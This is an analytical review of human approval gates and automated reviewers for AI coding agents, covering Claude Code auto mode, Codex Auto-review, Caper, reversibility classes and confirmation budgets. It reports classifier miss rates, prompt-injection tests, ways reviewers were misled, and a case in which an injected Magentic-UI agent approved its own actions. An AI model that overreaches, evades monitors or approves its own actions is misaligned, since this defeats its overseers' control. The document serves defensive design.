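The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging or sending internal data to outsiders. It then checks whether the user authorized the action. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission. Anthropic later added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

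The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps text planted by an attacker from reaching the classifier directly. A separate program scans incoming content and warns the agent about text that looks like an attack.

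This design makes some mistakes harder to detect. If the agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic accepted this limitation partly because the classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it also received the agent's messages and the results of its actions.

### What auto mode misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

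| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look spares users many interruptions by cutting the number of wrongly blocked actions from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless ones. But it also more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that run, to 17%. That figure is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

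In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized. A user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a pull request. The agent then proposes a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. The classifier detects that the command is destructive but treats the request as permission for more than the user mentioned. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved one similar action before. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

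Wang and colleagues argue that some ambiguity will remain however good models become, because the user never supplied the missing information. A more capable classifier might notice more often that the permission is unclear, but it would then have to refuse or ask, which brings back some of the interruptions.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on this weakness with 128 requests for work on servers and software releases in which the goal was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, and its classifier missed 70.3% of those it reviewed. The overall rate was higher partly because edits to project files, which skip the classifier, made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Anthropic lets these edits through because programmers can review and undo them with version control. That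 is reasonable for source code, but a bad edit to a configuration file can affect a live system before anyone reviews it. The 81% is far above Anthropic's 17% partly because the requests were deliberately ambiguous, so it doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the classifier's false alarm rate is very low. Suppose that one action in 1,000 overreaches. Among 100,000 actions, the classifier would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. The agent deals with most blocks itself, so these mistakes are much less tiresome for the user than the same proportion of false prompts would be. But a user who checks the blocked actions would soon learn that they are usually harmless.

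### Later tests of auto mode

By August 2026, Anthropic had several results supporting auto mode besides the experiment in which it blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people refused 13.6%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic had not seen the test attacks, this is fairly good evidence of a general improvement, although the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted.

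Trajectory Labs' tests of planted instructions are less informative about the classifier. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded in bypass mode, or about two in 2,160 if each model faced all 720. Auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent, so the lack of successful attempts is mostly due to the models themselves.

The comparison of flagged sessions is more favourable to auto mode but harder to interpret. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, as deleting rows from a live database would. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested. But users chose their own modes and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic also didn't publish how often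 it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall.

The evidence from Gusto, a payroll company, is even weaker. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. The classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

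### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI combined a sandbox with an automated reviewer in Codex. Commands run freely inside the sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

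The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests, more than the 97% that Claude Code users approve. An approval rate that high would look like rubber-stamping in a person, but the reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic requests that overreached. The 90.3% can't be compared directly with the 83% that auto mode caught in March, because Anthropic tested auto mode on real incidents, while OpenAI wrote the test cases for its reviewer.

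Unlike auto mode's classifier, the Codex reviewer can see the results of earlier commands and the messages the agent showed the user. It can also look up missing facts, according to OpenAI's documentation, though it rarely does. This extra information should help it check where a job number came from, but also exposes it to planted text. In the Trajectory Labs tests, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% with full access. The reviewer seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but full access also removes the sandbox, which may have stopped some of them. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

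Codex interrupts the agent after the automated reviewer refuses three requests in a row or ten of the last 50. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action, which is much narrower than a standing permission. The reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. They also warn that the reviewer wouldn't stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. The reviewer never sees what happens there, so an agent can delete a day's unsaved work within the project without anyone's approval.

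### Judging a command by its effects

Both companies' reviewers mostly evaluate a command without information about what it will do. For example, `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and recompiles the program, but a project file called the Makefile determines what it deletes. In some projects, the command may erase the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, then runs the command in the container without network access. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which servers it tried to contact. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy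 and tells the agent why.

Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, so someone who reads only the command can't tell the two apart.

| | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | none |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
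| Caper's model without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report of observed effects, the model could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless counterparts. Asking it to predict the effects reduced the harm further but left the false alarms unchanged. Only showing it the observed effects reduced both, which suggests that text-based reviewers need better information more than stricter rules.

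The tasks suit Caper unusually well, because Wu and colleagues designed them to hide the harm from anyone reading the command. On a broader set of 682 tasks by other researchers, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. In a fairer comparison, where Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, the rate was 10.0%. Auto mode also ran with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier and a Chinese model as its agent, so its results may differ from those of Anthropic's shipped product.

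Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve a command, about the same as its model took without the report. Agents safely finished fewer of the broader tasks with Caper (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%).

Rolling back a container can't recall an email or undo a change to a remote database, so Caper has to block network traffic while it tests a command, even though many useful commands need the network. A malicious program could also detect the test and delay the damage, or spread it over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt in these ways, and they recommend keeping human review for high-stakes actions.

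### Whether to replace human approvers or support them

Anthropic sought to justify making auto mode the default by showing that it is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and reports that auto mode did as well or better on every measure. That is a low standard because people catch so few dangerous commands, but it is the relevant one for most users, especially those who would otherwise choose bypass mode. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

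Willison, who also prefers auto mode to constant requests, worries more about planted instructions than about accidents. He describes a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch a malicious package before running the tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent the damage, because the command would look like ordinary preparation for a task the user requested. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Sandboxes can do this, but users need to know what a sandbox blocks before they can rely on it. Willison (2026), in a post on *How we contain Claude across products*, complained that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, and praised Anthropic for doing so.

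Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise capable systems for long periods lose the attention and skill that supervision requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a system works better, its operators get less practice and are less prepared when it fails.

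This objection applies to auto mode's last step. After twenty refusals, Claude Code hands decisions back to a user who may not have looked at the session for an hour. By then the agent has repeatedly proposed actions that the classifier flagged as dangerous, so the user takes over at one of the points where its actions are hardest to judge.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the models may learn to sound confident. The researchers don't show that this has happened with coding agents.

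Some proposals would redesign the approver's job. The tool could ask people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related changes for review. Employers could plant known errors to check whether reviewers still notice them, and give those who miss them a break or retraining. Employers could also rotate staff between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and stop rewarding them for sheer output.

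The research described earlier supports some of these proposals. Breaks restored attention in Mackworth's experiments, and bursts of common targets with feedback kept observers willing to report rare ones. Other proposals rest on studies of different work, such as essay writing, and Mitchell and colleagues didn't test the package on people who supervise agents. They acknowledge that users may dislike the extra effort and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer can impose breaks and rotations, but a programmer working alone can turn on bypass mode instead.

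They expect the objection that better-behaved models will make human oversight unnecessary. They answer that a flexible agent will always meet situations in which people want different things, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. The first point is stronger, since a legal requirement doesn't make oversight effective. It also matches auto mode's typical miss, where it is hard to know what the user agreed to.

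Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that agents should handle routine actions alone and that machines should check whatever doesn't require judgement. They differ mainly on doubtful actions. Anthropic's auto mode usually refuses these without involving the user, while Mitchell and colleagues would bring them to a well-prepared person. Nobody has tested which approach works better. Anthropic compared its classifier only with people who had ordinary prompts.

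## Approval gates that ask only before irreversible actions

With a reversibility-based gate, an agent asks for approval only before actions that people can't undo, or can undo only with great difficulty, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. In its framework for AI agents, Singapore's government recommends requiring human approval on four grounds: irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. In a US government consultation, Microsoft said that people should review only uncertain or high-impact actions, and Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a central weakness of confirmation requests.

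Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, formalize the case for asking first. They sort actions into four kinds: those that change nothing outside the agent, those with an exact inverse, those that people can compensate for (such as a booking they can cancel for a fee), and irreversible ones. Suppose the user changes the instructions partway through a task, after the agent has done something that conflicts with the new ones. Reversing an action with an exact inverse usually involves little loss, and compensating for an action always involves some. If the action was irreversible, the agent can't fully meet the new instructions, however well it plans. This follows directly from the definitions, but it shows that a better model can only make such mistakes less often, not repair them.

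A hypothetical example shows how much reversibility affects the value of an approval request. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a mistake and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes. If a mistake destroys data that takes 500 hours to rebuild, each request saves 15 minutes on average. If people can undo the mistake in five minutes, each request saves an average of 0.15 seconds, less time than it takes to click the button. The second figure assumes that someone notices the mistake while they can still undo it.

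However, the harm an action can do doesn't depend only on whether it can be undone. A thank-you email to a customer is irreversible but harmless, while a wrong price on a shop's website takes a minute to correct but can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore sorts actions by whether people can undo them and by how much damage a mistake would do.

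### Magentic-UI's three labels

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. The developers labelled each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agents need the user's approval to upload a file, which is always irreversible, but can scroll a page without asking. Clicking a button may be irreversible, because one button opens a menu and another pays for a pizza. For actions labelled "maybe", a language model decides whether to ask the user, based on the proposed action and the conversation so far.

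The model's instructions require approval for much more than irreversible actions, including any action that could affect someone's safety, damage data or privacy, affect other people, or cause changes that are complicated to undo. Sending an email or submitting a form should need approval, while an ordinary search should not. The model must also ask when it is unsure, which makes needless requests more likely.

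In a study with 12 first-time users, six thought the agent didn't need approval to add an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to reverse. Two others found the number of requests about right, and two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Three complained that the agent asked them to approve a change to the plan that they had requested themselves. Four wanted an answer besides yes and no.

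These preferences are close to the rule a reversibility-based gate should follow. But the sessions lasted only an hour, and the study measured opinions, not how many dangerous requests people would refuse.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested 24 attacks, and none succeeded with the default settings. Those settings combined approvals with a sandbox, so the test can't show how much the approvals contributed. For example, the agent asked the user before following an instruction to read a private login key, but the sandbox would have kept the key out of reach even if the user had approved.

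### The five Reversibility Classes

With only three labels, a booking that the user can cancel for a fee gets the same label as a public post that thousands of people have read. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes, each with a suggested rule for the agent.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state | Act, then notify the user |
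| R2, compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Act only with explicit authorization |

An action counts as restorable only if it meets three conditions:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
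- Whoever the agent is acting for can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Under the last condition, deleting a public message doesn't undo it. A log of an agent's changes might meet the first condition but neither of the others.

A program with fixed rules assigns the classes. It looks up the tool the agent wants to use and then checks the details, because previewing an edit has no effect but making it does. The program classifies an action with several effects by the most serious one and treats any tool it doesn't recognize as irreversible.

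The program also tracks what the agent has done in the session. Once the agent has read data, any action that could send data to a destination the user hasn't listed as safe counts as irreversible. This can include opening a web page, which looks like reading but can send the site's owner private information in the URL.

The approach suits tools with a narrow purpose, such as sending a message, much better than it suits shell commands. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, isn't necessarily harmless. Shell commands can start any program, so a cautious classifier would have to treat a large share of them as irreversible. Programmers would then have to approve test runs and setup scripts again.

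### Disagreement about what people can undo

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. They labeled 333 of the tools as having no effect and 115 (21.5%) as irreversible. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labeled only 31 as restorable.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of the labels with help from an AI model. Of the 148 tools that Sufi rated, 75 stayed in the same class, 67 moved to a higher one and six to a lower one. Sufi agreed with 85% of the labels at the two ends of the scale, but only 21% of those in between. Of the 31 tools labeled restorable, Sufi kept one in that class and moved the other 30 to classes that require approval. If those ratings are right, the gate would ask before almost every change.

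The review doesn't establish which labels are correct, because a co-author did it alone and mostly approved the model's suggestions in batches. But it shows that whether people can undo an action often depends on unstated assumptions, such as who might have seen the result and who has the authority to restore the old state.

The makers of these tools can also attach their own hints, for example that a tool only reads data or can destroy something. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes, 118 of 481 tools got a different label. A gate that relied on the hints would skip approval for 20 tools that need it under the draft labels, and require it for 41 that don't. This is a problem for designs such as the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which uses the hints to decide automatically when to ask for approval.

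Even a simple action can be reversible on one computer and irreversible on another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor with formatting buttons was lost in all three.

### The number of requests

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often their gate would interrupt people by applying it to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working on two public benchmarks. In 1,209 harmless runs with 8,761 actions, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times, which is about 1.6 requests per run, or 22% of all actions.

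They compared this with a gate that asks before every write (any action that changes something) and one that asks only about high-severity actions. The last two columns below show the daily load for someone whose agents complete 20 or 200 similar runs.

| Gate | Requests in harmless runs | Attacks covered, of 29 | Requests a day, 20 runs | Requests a day, 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every write | 1,895 | 18 | 31 | 313 |
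| Reversibility Classes | 1,904 | 29 | 31 | 315 |
| High-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 | 18 | 180 |

The Reversibility Classes gate therefore made slightly more requests than one that asks before every write. At ten seconds each, 315 requests would take more than 50 minutes a day. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

The gate eliminates so few requests because its default settings require approval for R2 and R3 actions as well as irreversible ones. Compared with a gate on every write, it mainly skips restorable changes, and few changes qualify. It also adds requests when the agent might be sending data out.

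Request rates varied widely around the average, depending on the type of work. Simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company produced about 95% of the requests. Among the other tasks, those in the messaging program Slack averaged 2.2 requests per run, and travel planning averaged 0.3. Neither benchmark covers ordinary programming, so the figures are weak evidence of what a coding agent's users would experience.

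The gate did better on attacks. The recordings include 949 runs with planted instructions, and the attackers reached their goal in 47 of them. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those successes to a particular action, and their gate would have asked about all 29. A gate on every write would have asked about only 18. The whole difference comes from treating web visits as a possible way to send data out. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, their gate also covered 18. The user would still have to refuse the request to stop an attack. If people refused 13.6% of these requests, the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, they would have stopped about four of the 29 attacks.

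### A gate for irreversible actions alone

A gate limited to irreversible actions could make far fewer requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 actions by agents using its models appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the share were the same in Waghmare and Sufi's harmless runs, this gate would make about one request a day for someone with 20 runs a day and about 12 for someone with 200.

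That estimate may be too low for many kinds of work. Claude rated each action without seeing everything the customer's system would do with it. Nearly half the actions came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files dozens of times, and those edits lower the share of actions that are irreversible.

Asking less often also protects people only if the remaining requests include the dangerous actions. The high-severity gate made 43% fewer requests than Reversibility Classes but covered only nine of the 29 attacks. To stop as many attacks as with Reversibility Classes, people would have to catch more than three times the share of attacks they were asked about. A 43% cut in requests seems unlikely to improve their attention that much. In Anthropic's experiment, there was a threefold difference between prompts early in a session and those that came after 50 or more others.

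### Whether people would read the requests

Most irreversible actions are emails, payments and posts that the user wanted, so dangerous requests would still be rare. If one run in 1,000 contained a dangerous action and the Reversibility Classes gate always asked about it, the user would see about 1,575 harmless requests for every dangerous one. A dangerous request would appear about every five days at 200 runs a day, or about every 50 days at 20 runs a day.

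Asking about every action would produce more than 7,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. The gate raises the proportion of dangerous requests to one in 1,575, but that is still rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to be a serious concern. The high-severity gate could make this worse. If it covered the same share of dangerous actions as it did of the attacks, the user would see about 2,900 harmless requests for each dangerous one, because it would remove a larger share of the dangerous requests than of the harmless ones.

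Rarity is probably not the main reason people miss dangerous requests. People in Yan's study often approved overreaching actions, even when those actions made up most of the requests they saw or when they had written the rules themselves. Anthropic's testers also missed most dangerous commands early in a session. Making dangerous actions a larger share of the requests should help, but many people would still approve things they shouldn't.

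Habituation could also spread from minor requests to serious ones, as it did from harmless notices to similar browser messages. The default Reversibility Classes gate requests approval for both a booking the user can cancel and a payment nobody can recover. If the two requests look alike, a user who approves dozens of bookings may approve the payment just as quickly.

Someone with 200 runs spread over an eight-hour day would reach 50 requests in about 75 minutes. After that many requests, Anthropic's testers caught very few dangerous commands. Someone with 20 runs a day would take more than one and a half working days to reach 50, with a night's rest in between. The testers' task was different, so these times are only a rough guide to when attention would fall.

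Claude Code users still reject many plans, which look different from permission prompts. Designers could make requests about irreversible actions equally distinctive.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that agents read and search without notifying the user, notify the user about changes that are easy to undo, and stop for approval only before irreversible or high-stakes actions. But it also suggests considering automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve. That would be dangerous for irreversible actions, because users who have stopped reading the requests also approve everything. The system would treat their approvals as evidence that the actions are safe and stop asking.

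An approval request can also fail because it doesn't show what the user would lose. Someone asked to approve deleting a table called "orders_old" can judge by little more than its name. The decision is much easier if the request also shows that the table has 40,000 rows, that a colleague changed it yesterday, and that the last backup is from March.

This objection has the strongest evidence, and designers can address it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved far fewer unsafe requests when the screen included the relevant facts. Anthropic already gives auto mode's classifier some of this information. For example, before a command that could discard a programmer's uncommitted changes, the classifier receives a list of the changes at risk. People who approve such commands themselves would benefit from the same list.

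The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends showing the agent's reasons as well. They may help when the agent has misunderstood the task, but an agent following an attacker's instructions can give a plausible reason for a harmful action, so facts that another program has checked are safer to rely on.

### Making actions reversible

A system can avoid many approval requests by making actions reversible before taking them. *Parallax* (2026) describes an agent system that saves a copy of the affected file, settings or data before any destructive change. A saved copy doesn't help with irreversible actions that affect outside systems, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for those.

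*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) divides actions in a similar way for agents that use skills, which are packaged instructions for a type of task. Reversible actions go through a transaction buffer without an approval request. A person has to approve every irreversible action unless the skill has passed a level of verification and declared the action in advance.

Zhai and colleagues recommend that software companies change their tools by adding ways to cancel an action, making actions reversible by default, or putting irreversible steps as late as possible. An agent with ten emails to send could hold them until the user has seen the finished work, which would replace ten interruptions with one review. The user could then judge the actual emails instead of predicting what the agent will write.

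A short delay before sending an email is even less disruptive, because the user only has to act if something is wrong. But the email goes out even if nobody looks at it, whereas an unanswered approval request stops the action. A delay is therefore reasonable for routine messages but much riskier for large payments.

Reversible actions also make it easier to correct an agent while it works. Zhai and colleagues tested a method for handling new instructions from the user partway through a task. The method finds the earliest action with lasting effects that conflicts with the new instructions, goes back to just before it and continues from there. This worked about as well as starting over and discarded about one-fifteenth as many completed steps. The tools were simulated, so real services might be harder to return to an earlier state.

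In the recordings that Waghmare and Sufi examined, saving copies eliminated only one of the 1,904 approval requests in harmless runs. The researchers allowed copies only when an agent added text to a private file, which was rare in those runs. Copies should help much more in programming, where most changes are to local files and version control already keeps the old versions. They would help less with bookings and refunds, which affect other people as soon as they go through.

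### Restoring a copy can erase later work

Suppose an agent changes a report at ten o'clock, a colleague adds a paragraph at eleven, and at noon someone notices the agent's mistake. Restoring the copy from before ten removes both the mistake and the colleague's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a file, each on four versions of a small text file.

| Later change by someone else | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
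|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In a different paragraph | Erases the later work | Stops and keeps the later work | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later work | Stops and keeps the later work | Stops and keeps the later work |

The results were the same for all four versions. Merging worked best, but it couldn't separate two changes to the same line. The tests also didn't include two people writing at the same time, which is common in shared documents.

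Databases and version control have the same problem. In one test, an agent created a table and someone else later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state, so a simple check would have counted the recovery as a success, even though the row was gone. In another test, an agent saved a change in the version control program Git, and then a colleague saved one. Undoing the latest change removed the colleague's work from the project history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk.

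The safer methods stop when they find later work, and a person has to decide what to keep. This is another confirmation request, but the person already knows that something has gone wrong, so they have a much better reason to read it than a programmer approving the fortieth routine command of the day.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a saved copy makes an action count as restorable only after the system has confirmed that the copy exists. If saving fails, the action returns to its original class and the gate requires approval as usual.

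### What a gate provides when attention is poor

An approval gate protects most reliably when nobody is available to approve the request. If an agent working overnight tries to delete a customer database, the request waits until someone answers, or the system refuses the action after a set time. This protection doesn't depend on how often reviewers catch harmful requests, provided that the system never treats a lack of response as approval.

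Even a user who rarely refuses dangerous requests can interrupt an attack that needs several approvals. If the user has a 13.6% chance of refusing each dangerous request, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one refusal in three requests is about 36%. The odds favour the attacker when one approval is enough and the agent can keep asking, as with the repeated sign-in requests at Uber.

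The pause also gives other software time to make a backup, check where a message is going or send the request to an automated reviewer, none of which requires the user's attention. The gate can also record the request, the decision and the result, as the system in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* does for irreversible actions. That record helps investigators work out what happened, but a recorded approval doesn't prove that the person understood the request, so an employer shouldn't treat it as proof when deciding who was at fault.

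Approval gates work only if the agent can't approve its own actions. Mozannar and colleagues turned off the protections in an experimental version of Magentic-UI and gave it planted instructions. The agent logged in to its own web interface, where it could approve its own actions.

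## How many confirmation requests to make

A confirmation budget limits how many requests a person receives and sets a rule for which actions prompt one. Suppose someone's agents take a hundred risky actions a day. With a budget of ten, the person reviews ten and the other ninety run with only automatic checks. Whether this is safer than sending all hundred requests depends on how much harm the other ninety actions could do and how quickly the person's attention falls as requests increase.

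### When one more request helps

A simple formula illustrates the trade-off. An action's expected harm is the chance that it goes wrong multiplied by the damage it would then do. If actions are ranked from most to least expected harm, H(n) is the total expected harm of the top n. The catch rate of someone who gets n requests is c(n). Asking about the top n actions therefore prevents expected harm of c(n) × H(n).

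Asking about one more action prevents some of that action's harm, but it also lowers the catch rate for all the others. The extra request is worth making only if

c(n + 1) × h(n + 1) > [c(n) − c(n + 1)] × H(n) + k

where k is the cost of the interruption. Suppose that ten actions have an expected harm of 10 each and ninety have an expected harm of 0.1 each.

| Requests | Catch rate (invented) | Expected harm covered | Harm prevented |
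|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 10% | 109 | 10.9 |

The person who gets a hundred requests prevents about a fifth as much harm as the person who gets ten. An eleventh request could prevent at most about 0.05 units of harm, so adding it does more harm than good if it lowers the catch rate by even a twentieth of a percentage point.

If attention never declined, the term in square brackets would be zero, and the rule would reduce to Herley's comparison of the harm prevented with the time spent. With fatigue, an action needs a higher expected harm to justify a request. In the example, if the catch rate falls evenly between ten and a hundred requests, asking about an eleventh action helps only if its expected harm is above about 0.9, even if the interruption takes no time.

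If a longer list of actions requiring confirmation lowered the average catch rate as much as in Anthropic's experiment, from 17% to 5%, it would have to cover 3.4 times as much expected harm as the shorter list to be equally protective. It is unlikely to cover that much more if the shorter list already includes the worst actions.

Real rankings will put some dangerous actions too low, and a system that could rank actions perfectly would hardly need a person to confirm them. The rule can also stop adding requests too soon. If attention falls steeply and then levels off, further requests reduce it only slightly, so comparing a few total request budgets is safer than adding requests one at a time. When a tool also has an automated reviewer, h should include only the harm that the reviewer would let through.

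Some experimental evidence supports asking for confirmation less often. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a study by Kale and colleagues in which sending people only the cases flagged by a monitor caught about 15% more misbehaviour than blanket oversight did. The monitor's false alarm rate was 1%. The agents in that study were misbehaving covertly in a test environment, and Jarmak warns against expecting the same gain in ordinary code review.

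A limit on confirmation requests also limits how many false alarms an automated reviewer can raise. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a million harmless actions produce 10,000 requests. If a company's agents take 20,000 harmless actions a day and its staff can handle 20 requests a day, the reviewer can flag at most one harmless action in 1,000.

### Simulating a reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a tiring reviewer on 125 actions by coding agents. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system asked about every action that scored above a threshold. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

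r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C requests. Each request beyond C lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until the chance reaches 20% after 40 more requests. Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions to ask about so that the least danger got through.

| Capacity | Best share to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when asking about all |
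|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about every action was worse than asking about the best share of actions at all three capacities. When Turan left fatigue out and treated a missed dangerous action as far worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. The result therefore depends on the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has yet fitted such a curve to data from people who approve agent actions.

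The curve is partly realistic. Its 80% fall over 40 requests is close to the roughly 70% fall among Anthropic's testers. But the simulated reviewer starts at 100%, and the testers started at about 17%.

The best shares of 64% and 72% shouldn't be used as targets for real systems. Turan chose difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. In ordinary work, where very few actions are dangerous, the best share is probably much lower.

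The simulation also shows how hard it is to rank actions by risk. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. The reviewers were simulated, but a team that sets a budget will also have to decide whose tolerance for risk to use.

Frequent requests can also help an attacker, who can hide one malicious action among many harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer's capacity is 25 requests. If the system requests confirmation for 88% of harmless actions, 50 of them produce 44 requests, and the reviewer then misses the malicious action about 40% of the time. If the system requests confirmation for only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to miss anything. By 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time at either rate, so a lower request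 rate delays this attack but doesn't prevent it.

### Scheduling checks to save time

Some confirmation requests are meant to save time rather than prevent a disaster. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied when an agent should pause during a long task to have the user check its work. The researchers first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking a hotel. When the result was wrong, people usually went through the agent's steps in order until they found the first mistake. They corrected it and waited while the agent redid everything from that point. Checking late makes this repair longer, but each check also takes time.

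Their model calculates the expected time to finish a task. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let V(x) be the shortest expected time needed to finish from step x. In simplified notation, the expected time is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m between i and j where the first error could be. To find that error, the user has to inspect each step from i + 1 to m, and the agent then redoes steps m to j. A program finds the schedule with the lowest total by working backwards from the last step, which always gets a check.

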